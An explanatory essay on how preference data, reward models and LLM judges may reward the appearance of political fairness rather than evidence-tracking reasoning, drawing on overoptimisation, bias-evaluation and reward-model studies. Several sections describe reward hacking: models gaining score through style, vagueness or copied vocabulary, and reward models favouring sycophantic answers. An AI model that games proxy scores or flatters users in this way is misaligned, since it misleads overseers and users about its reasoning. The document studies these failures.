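# Rewarding the appearance of fairness versus rewarding fair reasoning in language models

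## How language models are trained to be fair

Developers first train a large language model, a program that produces text, to predict the next word in a huge body of writing. They then train it further by rewarding some answers over others. They use this later training to teach many kinds of conduct, including fairness on contested questions, where different conclusions benefit different sides, whether parties, groups or positions. The reward usually comes from a person or program that reads only the finished answer. It is disputed how far such a reward produces fair reasoning, which follows the strength of the evidence whichever side the evidence helps, and how far it produces text that merely looks fair.

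Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. The chatbot replies that economists disagree, with some studies finding little effect from moderate increases and others finding job losses among young and inexperienced workers. It adds that much may depend on the size of the increase and the local labour market, and that thoughtful people hold both views. The chatbot keeps a calm tone, describes both sides, and softens its claims with words such as "may" and "some".

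A grader who reads this answer can confirm all of that and, with more time, check whether such studies exist. But the grader cannot tell from the text what the chatbot would have written if the stronger studies had pointed the other way, or if a union organiser had asked the question instead of a restaurant owner. A model could produce the same answer because it matches the state of the research, or because answers of this shape have scored well on every political question, including questions where the research is lopsided.

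Human graders also find it hard to separate fairness from their general liking for an answer. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 divisive policy issues. Ratings of fairness correlated strongly with ratings of approval, of bias and of whether the answer included the rater's own view. Earlier research on news credibility, which the paper cites, similarly found that readers' impressions of accuracy, fairness and completeness all reflect a single underlying factor. The 20 issues were deliberately questions of value, for which broad approval may be close to what fairness means. Approval is a weaker guide to fairness on the minimum-wage question, which is partly a question of fact.

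### Preference data and reward models

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, explains that comparing two answers is often easier and more reliable than scoring a single answer. Developers therefore collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which answer a rater chose. The rater may be a hired annotator, an expert or another AI model.

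From these records developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, r. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), this means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, and a score measures quality only relative to other scores.

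*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, gives an example. The developers took an existing language model with 72 billion parameters, added a component that outputs one number, and trained the result in a single pass over pairs of answers that people had compared. They call this number a "proxy metric" for the quality of an answer.

The data used to train a reward model record which answer a rater chose but not why. A rater may have picked one answer about the minimum wage because it described the research correctly, or because it sounded less pushy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the method, because the reward model has to infer what mattered from patterns across many similar pairs and tends to pick up surface correlations. If carefully weighed answers also tend to contain "on the other hand",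 a reward model can predict the raters' choices fairly well from that phrase alone.

### LLM judges

Developers can also obtain a score from an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers against written instructions. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge graded summaries of legislative debates from 1 to 5 on each of four axes: coverage of the main topics, factual alignment with the transcript, coherence of argument, and political neutrality. Because factual alignment had its own axis, a neutral-sounding summary could lose marks for invented details.

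Written instructions make the criteria visible, which choices alone do not, but a judge can still misapply them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade pairs of political answers. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer appeared helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request.

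### Training against the score

A score becomes a training signal through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model or judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with fresh answers from the adjusted model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which in words is to maximise

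average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved. The constant β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. Developers include the penalty because training changes the model's answers, and the reward model may score unfamiliar kinds of answer inaccurately.

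The reward in this formula is a proxy, something measurable that developers reward in place of what they want. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as compression, because people want many things from an answer but the score has only one dimension. Very different answers can therefore receive the same score. In their example, a flawed evaluator gives equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Optimisation then favours whichever route to a high score is easier to learn. They expect this to be the superficial route, since an authoritative tone or tidy formatting is easier to produce than better reasoning. They offer this as a hypothesis that would unify many observed failures.

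Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxy and gold models. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

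One of their two optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the gold score followed a simple curve,

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the penalty above.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted it on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparison data improved the gold score. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty helped no more than stopping the training early would have.

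A proxy need not be perfect to be safe, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Optimisation does harm when the proxy's errors favour the same behaviour that optimisation favours. The paper also describes an example from Wahi's work, in which a revised prompt raised a score for the quality of a system's stated rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had merely copied the expected vocabulary and identified defects no more precisely than before.

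The experiment by Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human raters, so the fall in the gold model's score shows a proxy drifting away from the raters' judgments. The experiment could not measure whether raters' judgments track fairness. If raters choose answers by how fair they look, a reward model could copy their choices perfectly and still reward the appearance of fairness, and more preference data of the same kind would not help.

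### What developers say they reward

In a method it calls character training, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match a set of written traits. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists seven traits related to politics as examples of those the company had used since early 2024. One is that nobody should be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal, and it includes the line "I want to come across as thoughtful and fair to everyone I interact with." Another is that the model tries to "understand and explain different perspectives" and does not defend only liberal or only conservative positions.

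Coming across as fair depends on the reader's impression, so a model can satisfy this trait by having no slant or by having one that readers fail to notice. A grader who knows the subject can check how well a model explains a perspective, by asking whether the people who hold it would recognise the account. This check covers only the explanation, so a model could pass it by describing both positions on the minimum wage faithfully and still misjudge which has the better evidence.

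None of the seven traits directly requires the model to follow the evidence where it favours one side, although two call for objective discussion and one for "objective data". Anthropic includes factual accuracy in a separate list of ideal behaviours, which it also puts into the instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation. The company calls the traits experimental and says it revises them regularly. It does not explain in the post how it scores how closely an answer matches a trait, so outsiders cannot tell how much the wording about impressions has mattered. Anthropic measures the outcome by comparing answers to paired requests from opposing political perspectives.

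OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The judge checked for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes. Three mainly concern wording and two concern content, though OpenAI does not group them this way.

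| Axis | What the judge penalises | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for instance with scare quotes | Wording |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the political stance in the prompt | Wording |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Wording |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side | Content |
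| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Content |

OpenAI reported that its two GPT-5 models, then its newest, scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. The earlier scores were already low, with worst-case figures of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Emotionally charged prompts, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias. The company said it wanted an evaluation to "test and train" its models, though it did not say that it used the judge's scores directly as a reward.

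A model can improve its scores on the wording axes by changing only its phrasing. If it puts "critics argue that" before an opinion, the opinion no longer counts as the model's own, though it may take up just as much of the answer. The asymmetric coverage axis is closer to measuring substance, and because it requires that perspectives be legitimate, the judge has some room to discount a refuted claim. But no axis scores whether the answer's claims are true or whether each position gets the weight its evidence deserves.

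Discussing the OpenAI and Anthropic studies in *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argued that neutrality and truth are different, and that developers also need to test factual accuracy and whether a model can tell empirical claims from value judgments. He also objected that both companies had used their own models as judges. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that models which focus on accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side. Accuracy also matters commercially, because the US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, told federal agencies to buy only language models developed to be both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

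OpenAI has a partial reply, because its post observes that an answer can be slanted through framing and selective evidence even when each fact in it is correct. A test of accuracy would therefore have to stand beside a test of bias and could not replace it. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, scored the two separately. They also called it circular to derive criteria for bias from models' own outputs, as OpenAI had done. Their LLM judges, which they calibrated against expert ratings, graded the answers of four models to 3,135 prompts about politics and the news:

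| Model | Answers that passed as neutral | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy and third on neutrality. Claude nearly matched the top neutrality score but made a false claim in about four out of ten answers. These results warrant some caution because longer answers contain more claims and so more chances of an error, and Claude's answers averaged 17 checkable claims against GPT-5.5's 14. Hall is also a co-author of *NewsBench*, and its publisher, Forum AI, builds such evaluations as a business.

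In the same study, experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral than about whether a claim was true, which is one reason neutrality is easier to reward than accuracy. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the experts reached 0.72 on neutrality but only 0.39 on truth. Most of the disagreement about truth was over how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether the evidence was enough to support the words "most states".

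## What fair reasoning is and how it differs from looking fair

Fair reasoning is distinct from both the neutrality and the truth that Wilde and colleagues scored, because it concerns how a conclusion would change with the evidence or with who stands to gain. The definition has two conditions:

- Invariance: if only the side that benefits changes, and the evidence stays equally strong, the reasoner gives the evidence the same weight.
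- Responsiveness: if the evidence changes, the conclusion changes with it, and strong evidence moves it further than weak evidence.

A chatbot that replies "reasonable people disagree" to every contested question satisfies invariance perfectly but fails responsiveness, because no evidence would ever change its reply. A columnist who takes in every new study but finds the welcome ones more persuasive is responsive but fails invariance.

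### A worked example

Take the claim that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Landlords' groups gain if people accept it, and groups that campaign for rent control lose. Suppose that two studies together favour the claim 4 to 1, meaning that their results were four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on a belief:

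prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Someone who starts at 50% has prior odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by four gives 4 to 1, or 80%. If the studies had the same methods and sample sizes but the opposite findings, they would count 4 to 1 against the claim, and a fair reader who starts at 50% would end at 20%.

A reader who is partial to landlords also reaches 80% on the original studies. This reader dismisses the mirrored studies on the grounds that the samples were small and the cities unusual, and stays at 50%. On the original studies alone, the two readers reach the same conclusion and could defend it in the same words.

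Now suppose both start at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The fair reader reaches 28 to 3 on the original studies, or about 90%, and 7 to 12 on the mirrored ones, or about 37%. The rise is 20 percentage points and the fall is 33, although the reader gave both sets of studies the same weight. This difference disappears in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39 to the log-odds from any starting point, and a ratio of 1 to 4 subtracts the same amount.

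| Reader | Start | After the studies | After the mirrored studies | Movement in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50% | 80% | 20% | +1.39 and −1.39 |
| Partial | 50% | 80% | 50% | +1.39 and 0 |
| Fair | 70% | 90% | 37% | +1.39 and −1.39 |
| Partial | 70% | 90% | 70% | +1.39 and 0 |
| Always says "people disagree" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 and 0 |

A test of fair reasoning should compare changes in log-odds rather than end points. Invariance requires the two changes to be equal in size, and responsiveness requires them to be nonzero and follow the evidence.

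*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, an essay on the psychology of political belief, also locates bias in the likelihood ratio. People can start from different prior odds without being biased. An unbiased reader sets the likelihood ratio by criteria that tend towards the truth. In confirmation bias, the reader's existing belief affects the ratio, and in politically motivated reasoning, the reader's political leanings do.

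### Neutrality, balance, civility and accuracy

Several other qualities are mistaken for fairness, and writing can have any of them without being fair. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, defines neutral writing as writing that takes no position on a disputed issue. Under this definition, supporting a midpoint between the two camps is not neutral, because a moderate view is also a position. Someone who weighed the rent-control studies fairly and became 80% confident in a conclusion could remain neutral by withholding it, but stating it would still be fair.

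In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use "neutrality" more broadly, to mean the absence of bias, and argue that AI systems cannot fully achieve it. Their reasons include biases in training data and algorithms, which would also hinder fair reasoning. But a model can partly meet each condition in the definition of fair reasoning, so a developer can measure whether it is getting closer to meeting them.

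Balance concerns how much space each side gets. Sanger says that equal space seems fair at first sight but is not always fair. When the evidence favours one position 4 to 1, equal space can become false balance, which presents both positions as equally supported. Civility concerns how an answer treats the people who hold a view, and a writer can be polite while dismissing either a good study or a bad one.

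Accuracy is harder to separate from fairness, because fair reasoning is valuable largely for the true beliefs it tends to produce. On a single question, though, the two can easily diverge. If a fair reader judges the evidence well and puts many claims at 80%, about one in five of those claims will still be false. The reader who is partial to landlords will be right whenever the landlords are. A reader can also be invariant and inaccurate, for instance by treating every 4-to-1 result as 2 to 1, whichever side it helps. Accuracy is better evidence of fairness over a large set of questions in which the truth favours each side about equally often, because a partial reader will then make most of the errors in one direction.

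### Approval by both sides

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging an answer's neutrality by whether readers approve of it. Under this standard, a model addressing a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side approve of, with the same share approving on both. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

Stray and colleagues later made the idea exact. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method first discards any answer if another does at least as well with both sides and better with at least one. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier. From these, it then picks the answer with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

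In their study, answers that GPT 5.4 wrote from a conservative perspective had an average approval of 0.74 from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.48 from the more liberal side. Answers from a liberal perspective averaged 0.47 from the conservative side and 0.75 from the liberal side. Answers with a short paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 and 0.69, respectively, and an answer in this format was the maximum-equal-approval answer on 60% of the issues.

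Stray also explains why never changing anyone's mind is a poor standard of neutrality. Developers could train a model to meet it by penalising every shift in users' voting intentions, but the model would then have to hide or dispute the facts most likely to persuade them. This argument for responsiveness also counts against equal approval. If new studies reversed the evidence on rent control and neither side noticed, the answer with the highest equal approval would stay the same.

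Stray and colleagues expect the standard to favour factual answers anyway, because people object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they leave this for future research. One of their results gives some reason to doubt it. Participants rated answers that argued only their own side about as fair as balanced answers, which scored at most 2% lower on average.

### When looks and reasoning come apart

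| | The reasoning is fair | The reasoning is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| The answer looks fair | Studies of a local rent cap are evenly split, and the model gives each side equal space. If the studies had favoured one side, it would have said so. | A calm answer points out a real flaw in a study that hurts the landlords' case and passes over the same flaw in a study that helps it. |
| The answer looks unfair | Asked whether vaccines cause autism, the model says flatly that they do not and gives the opposing view no space, because large studies have settled the matter. | The model gives the same flat and correct reply about vaccines, but would have repeated the health authorities' position whatever the studies had found. |

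Any grader who rewards a both-sides layout would mark down the fair answer about vaccines. The two models' vaccine answers could also match word for word, in which case a grader could tell the models apart only by comparing how they respond to different evidence.

### Objectivity as a ritual

Journalists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. For *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972) observed reporters and editors who worked to tight deadlines and could face a libel suit or a reprimand for a mistake. Appealing to their own judgment of what mattered gave them little protection, because critics were often attacking that judgment. They could defend themselves better by pointing to procedures visible on the page: quoting both sides, adding supporting facts, putting opinions in quotation marks, opening with the most important facts,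 and labelling interpretation as analysis.

In one of Tuchman's examples, a senator says the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter cannot check this before the deadline, so he asks the secretary of defense, who denies it. The reporter prints both statements, which gives the story two sides, but he has verified neither. In another case, a reporter who sympathised with a rally against the military draft filled his story with quoted phrases he agreed with. His editors, who opposed the rally, praised the story.

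Tuchman calls a procedure a ritual if it has little or only tangential relevance to its purpose, and she calls these rituals strategic because they deflect criticism. A procedure can be a ritual even if it is the best means known, as bleeding patients once was for fever. She concludes that the procedures can show that a journalist tried to be objective, but not that the journalist succeeded.

Rules of this kind can also keep sound judgments out of print. Jagannathan and Morse (2026), in *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity*, identify three principles behind the journalistic ideal: report just the facts, favour neither side, and avoid emotive language. They describe how, in the 1950s, such principles stopped reporters from assessing Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations of communism in their articles, so the reporters passed on some that they knew to be false. The reporters had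 weighed the evidence correctly, but their neutral text didn't show readers that judgment. Jagannathan and Morse conclude that journalists should treat the principles as rules of thumb.

### How people judge mixed evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the classic experiment on partial weighing, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding the opposite.

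For each study, the students first saw a card with the result and rated how far it had changed their views. They then saw a second card that described the method and the criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote down their reasons, and again rated the change in their views. All the scales ran from −8 to 8. Lord and colleagues varied which of two research methods went with which finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the pattern of ratings:

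| Average rating | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Quality, rated by opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Convincingness, rated by supporters | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Convincingness, rated by opponents | −2.1 | 0.1 |

By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Even the study that contradicted their views seemed to strengthen them, and supporters reported moving 0.7 points towards the death penalty after reading its details. But when the students had seen only the result cards, both groups reported moving in the direction of each finding. They diverged only after reading the methods and criticisms, which suggests that they used legitimate methodological objections selectively.

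Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found nearly the same pattern. They dispute what it shows, because the original experiment had no control group and asked students to estimate how much their own views had changed. When they randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock add that no replication that measured attitudes directly, before and after, has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes polarisation as real but infrequent.

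There is stronger evidence for the biased ratings themselves, which *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) calls well established. Guess and Coppock reconcile the two findings with a point from Gerber and Green's *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), that people can call a study poor and still change their minds because of it. A language model's criticisms of a study could likewise fail to match how much weight it gave the study, so they are an unreliable guide to that weight.

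Moving in the direction of the evidence is also not enough for invariance. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* describes an experiment in which people read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat tax. Compared with people who had not read it, Republicans were 1.13 points more favourable to the tax on a seven-point scale, and Democrats were 0.54 points more favourable. The gap could reflect partiality or other differences between the groups. To tell which, a researcher would also need to test an equally strong article that helped the Democrats. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy for partial weighing.

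### Different priors

One objection to the definition is that people with different priors may rightly trust studies differently. A person with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect an error in a study that contradicts it. MacCoun (1998) likewise holds in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that not every bias in interpreting research is improper.

Two readers can reasonably disagree about the quality of the same study because they started with different beliefs about its conclusion. Suppose a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one is right half the time. The study reports that rent control reduces supply. A reader who already thought this 80% likely should now put the chance that the study is sound at 60%, while a reader who thought it 20% likely should put that chance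 at only 34%.

But the study had a 70% chance of reporting this result if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Neither figure depends on what the reader believed beforehand, so both readers should multiply their odds by the same 7/3. Different ratings of a study, like those in the death-penalty experiment, are therefore weak evidence of partiality on their own, and different changes in log-odds are stronger evidence.

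Readers may also hold different beliefs about research methods or sources, and then even the same evidence can legitimately shift their views by different amounts. The definition allows for this because it compares how each reader treats evidence on one side with how that same reader treats evidence on the other. Someone who distrusts comparisons between neighbouring cities when the results favour tenants has to distrust them equally when they favour landlords. If landlords paid for a study, a result in their favour deserves less weight than a result against them, so a properly mirrored version of the study has to change the funder as well as the finding.

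The definition does rule out counting a prior twice, first as the starting point and again as a reason to give less weight to any evidence against it. Cultural Cognition, a website on the psychology of political disagreement, explains that people who do this can still approach the truth if they also apply valid criteria, but more slowly.

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated political motives from prior beliefs. He told people that their median estimate of a politically charged quantity was too high or too low, and asked whether the source of that message was truthful. By definition, people think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below their median, so an unbiased reader would learn nothing about the source from either message. Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

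### Questions of value

Most political questions mix values with facts, and both conditions of the definition apply to the factual part. The definition seems to offer little on the part that evidence cannot settle. For example, whether a city should cap rents depends partly on how much the interests of current tenants count against those of people still looking for a home. No study can settle that, although Stray and colleagues note that facts about a policy's consequences can lead people to change their values. But if the studies on housing supply came out the other way, the argument that rent caps hurt future tenants should become weaker in the model's answer, even if the answer never recommends a policy.

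The part that is purely about values has no evidence to respond to, but invariance still requires the model to hold both sides to the same standard of argument. If it tests the case for tenants' security against the hardest counterexample, it has to do the same to the case for property rights. For this kind of symmetry, Stray and colleagues draw on John Stuart Mill, who argued for engaging with opposing views in their most persuasive form, and John Rawls, who proposed choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own position in society. A model that has weighed the evidence on housing supply and tested both sides' arguments equally may fairly conclude that reasonable people disagree about whose interests should come first.

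## What reward models respond to: style and substance

A reward model scores one finished answer at a time, so it cannot directly check either condition of fair reasoning and can respond only to features of the text. Some of these features come from weighing evidence soundly, such as raising the same objection against two studies with the same flaw. Others, such as a calm tone, hedges or a both-sides layout, are surface markers that readers take as signs of fairness.

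### How training amplifies a slight preference

Suppose that raters compare answers about rent control. When two answers differ only in style, raters choose the fairer-sounding one 69% of the time. When two answers differ only in how well they weigh the studies, raters choose the sounder one 62% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula adds about 0.8 to the score for the style and 0.5 for the sound weighing. An answer with the style but partial weighing then scores 0.8, and a plain answer with sound weighing scores 0.5:

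P(the styled but unfair answer wins) = σ(0.8 − 0.5) = σ(0.3) ≈ 57%

Reinforcement learning can widen this lead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result for training with a KL penalty: at the optimum, the model's probability of writing an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer at first, and β is 0.1, the styled answer ends up e³, or about 20, times as likely as the plain one. It then makes up 95% of the output, although raters preferred it only 57% of the time. With β at 1, its share would be 57%.

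An answer with both qualities would score 1.3 and beat the other two, so this reward does not discourage sound weighing. But style alone earns 0.8 of the 1.3 points. If style is also easier to learn, as Wang and colleagues expect, a model can get most of the reward before its weighing improves.

The reward model can also learn a stronger preference for a style than raters have. This can happen when better-researched answers tend to be written in that style, because the model may reward the style for appeal that came from the research.

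### Testing one feature at a time

To measure the effect of one feature, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in that feature and little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such counterfactual pairs for five features. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than comparing either with the original, so that any effects of GPT-4o's rewriting style would appear in both.

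The study used 100 questions for each feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, then scored the pairs.

| Feature | What the rewrite adds | How often the reward models chose the answer with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Extra words with little extra content | 60.1% |
| Structure | Lists and similar formatting | 89.5% |
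| Jargon | Technical terms where plain ones would do | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user's opinion | Somewhat less often than people did |
| Vagueness | Many general claims in place of a few specific ones | About 61% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Three LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

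Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of these biases in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a structured layout, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, which alone would correspond to a reward difference of 0.64 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the counterfactual pairs, far more often than annotators had in the training data. But people who judged those pairs chose it about as often as the reward models did, so by the standard of what people like, the reward models made little error.

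Jargon gives clearer evidence that reward models respond to a misplaced cue. In the training data, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because technical answers were often better in other ways. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the one with jargon 20.9% of the time, while reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

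### Vagueness

Vagueness is the closest of the five features to empty balance, in which an answer names many considerations but takes no position on any of them. GPT-4o was told to make the vague version of each answer an overview that "sounds comprehensive" because it touches on many aspects without giving detail. The specific version had to be about as long but go deeper into the most relevant aspect.

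One question was about research on getting computers to generate clarifying questions. The specific answer described the shift to newer kinds of neural network and explained how researchers train them on dialogues that contain ambiguities. The vague answer made a general remark about each of several topics: objectives, data, methods, evaluation, applications and future challenges. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

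Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. That also makes vagueness a problem for fairness. "The effects of rent control depend on many economic and social factors" will remain true whatever the next study finds, so it fails responsiveness just as "reasonable people disagree" does. A critic can check a specific claim about housing supply against the evidence.

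However, all 100 test questions were about research on language technology, where readers want detail, and none were political. The three people who judged the pairs were the researchers themselves. The vague answer in the example also had a series of labelled topics, so the reward models may score vague answers highly partly because those answers are structured.

### Biases in newer reward models

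*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on their sensitivity to subtle differences in content and their resistance to style. Even the best struggled to do better than random guessing when style interfered. Developers have since curated their training data to remove particular biases, with mixed results.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, whose answers can grow longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a correct answer of about 480 words. The oldest of the five models was much better at recognising the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer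 above a long correct one. Their developers had apparently overcorrected for the old preference for length.

The models treated doubt more uniformly. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to questions with known solutions. Ideally, a reward model that knows the subject would score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. All five models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average.

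Penalising doubt makes some sense when the answer is certain. On a contested question, it would count against a chatbot that accurately reported mixed evidence. These reward models also penalised a common hedge, which is evidence that reward models do not favour every marker of fairness.

Sycophancy is more directly relevant to invariance, since a sycophantic answer changes with the person who asks. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question and counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The leaderboard's top model did so 31% of the time.

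The researchers also found two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% depending on the position of the correct answer in a list. Scores also varied with how closely a text resembled the typical output of particular language models. These correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual models. A language model could therefore gain or lose some reward for writing in its usual style.

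### What people say they value and what they reward

Reward models learn from people's choices, so some of these biases may begin with the raters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want with what they reward. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first stated how much various qualities of an AI answer mattered to them, then rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare ratings of different answers to the same question.

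The table gives the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, holding the other measured features and the model's identity constant.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Phrases that signal viewpoints, such as "on the other hand" or "critics" | +0.65 |
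| Phrases that signal caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Words that signal balance increased reward about a ninth as much as length did. But people can also take length as a sign of balance. When participants rated how well their preferred answer summarised multiple viewpoints, they gave longer answers higher ratings. These ratings were about as strongly associated with length as with viewpoint phrases (0.09 and 0.08 on a standardised scale).

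About 30% of the conversations concerned controversial topics. In these, an extra standard deviation of length added 1.68 points more to a response's rating than in conversations on subjects participants chose themselves. Relevance to the prompt added 1.43 points less, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 1.18 points smaller. A reward model trained on these ratings could therefore learn to favour long answers more strongly on contested questions than elsewhere, and to penalise refusals less.

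People's stated priorities did not predict these patterns well. On average, participants rated the importance of summarising different viewpoints at 76 out of 100. Those who ranked it higher among their priorities did not reward viewpoint phrases detectably more, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as good at summarising viewpoints. So people may well reward the coverage they say they want, and counting stock phrases may be a poor way to measure it.

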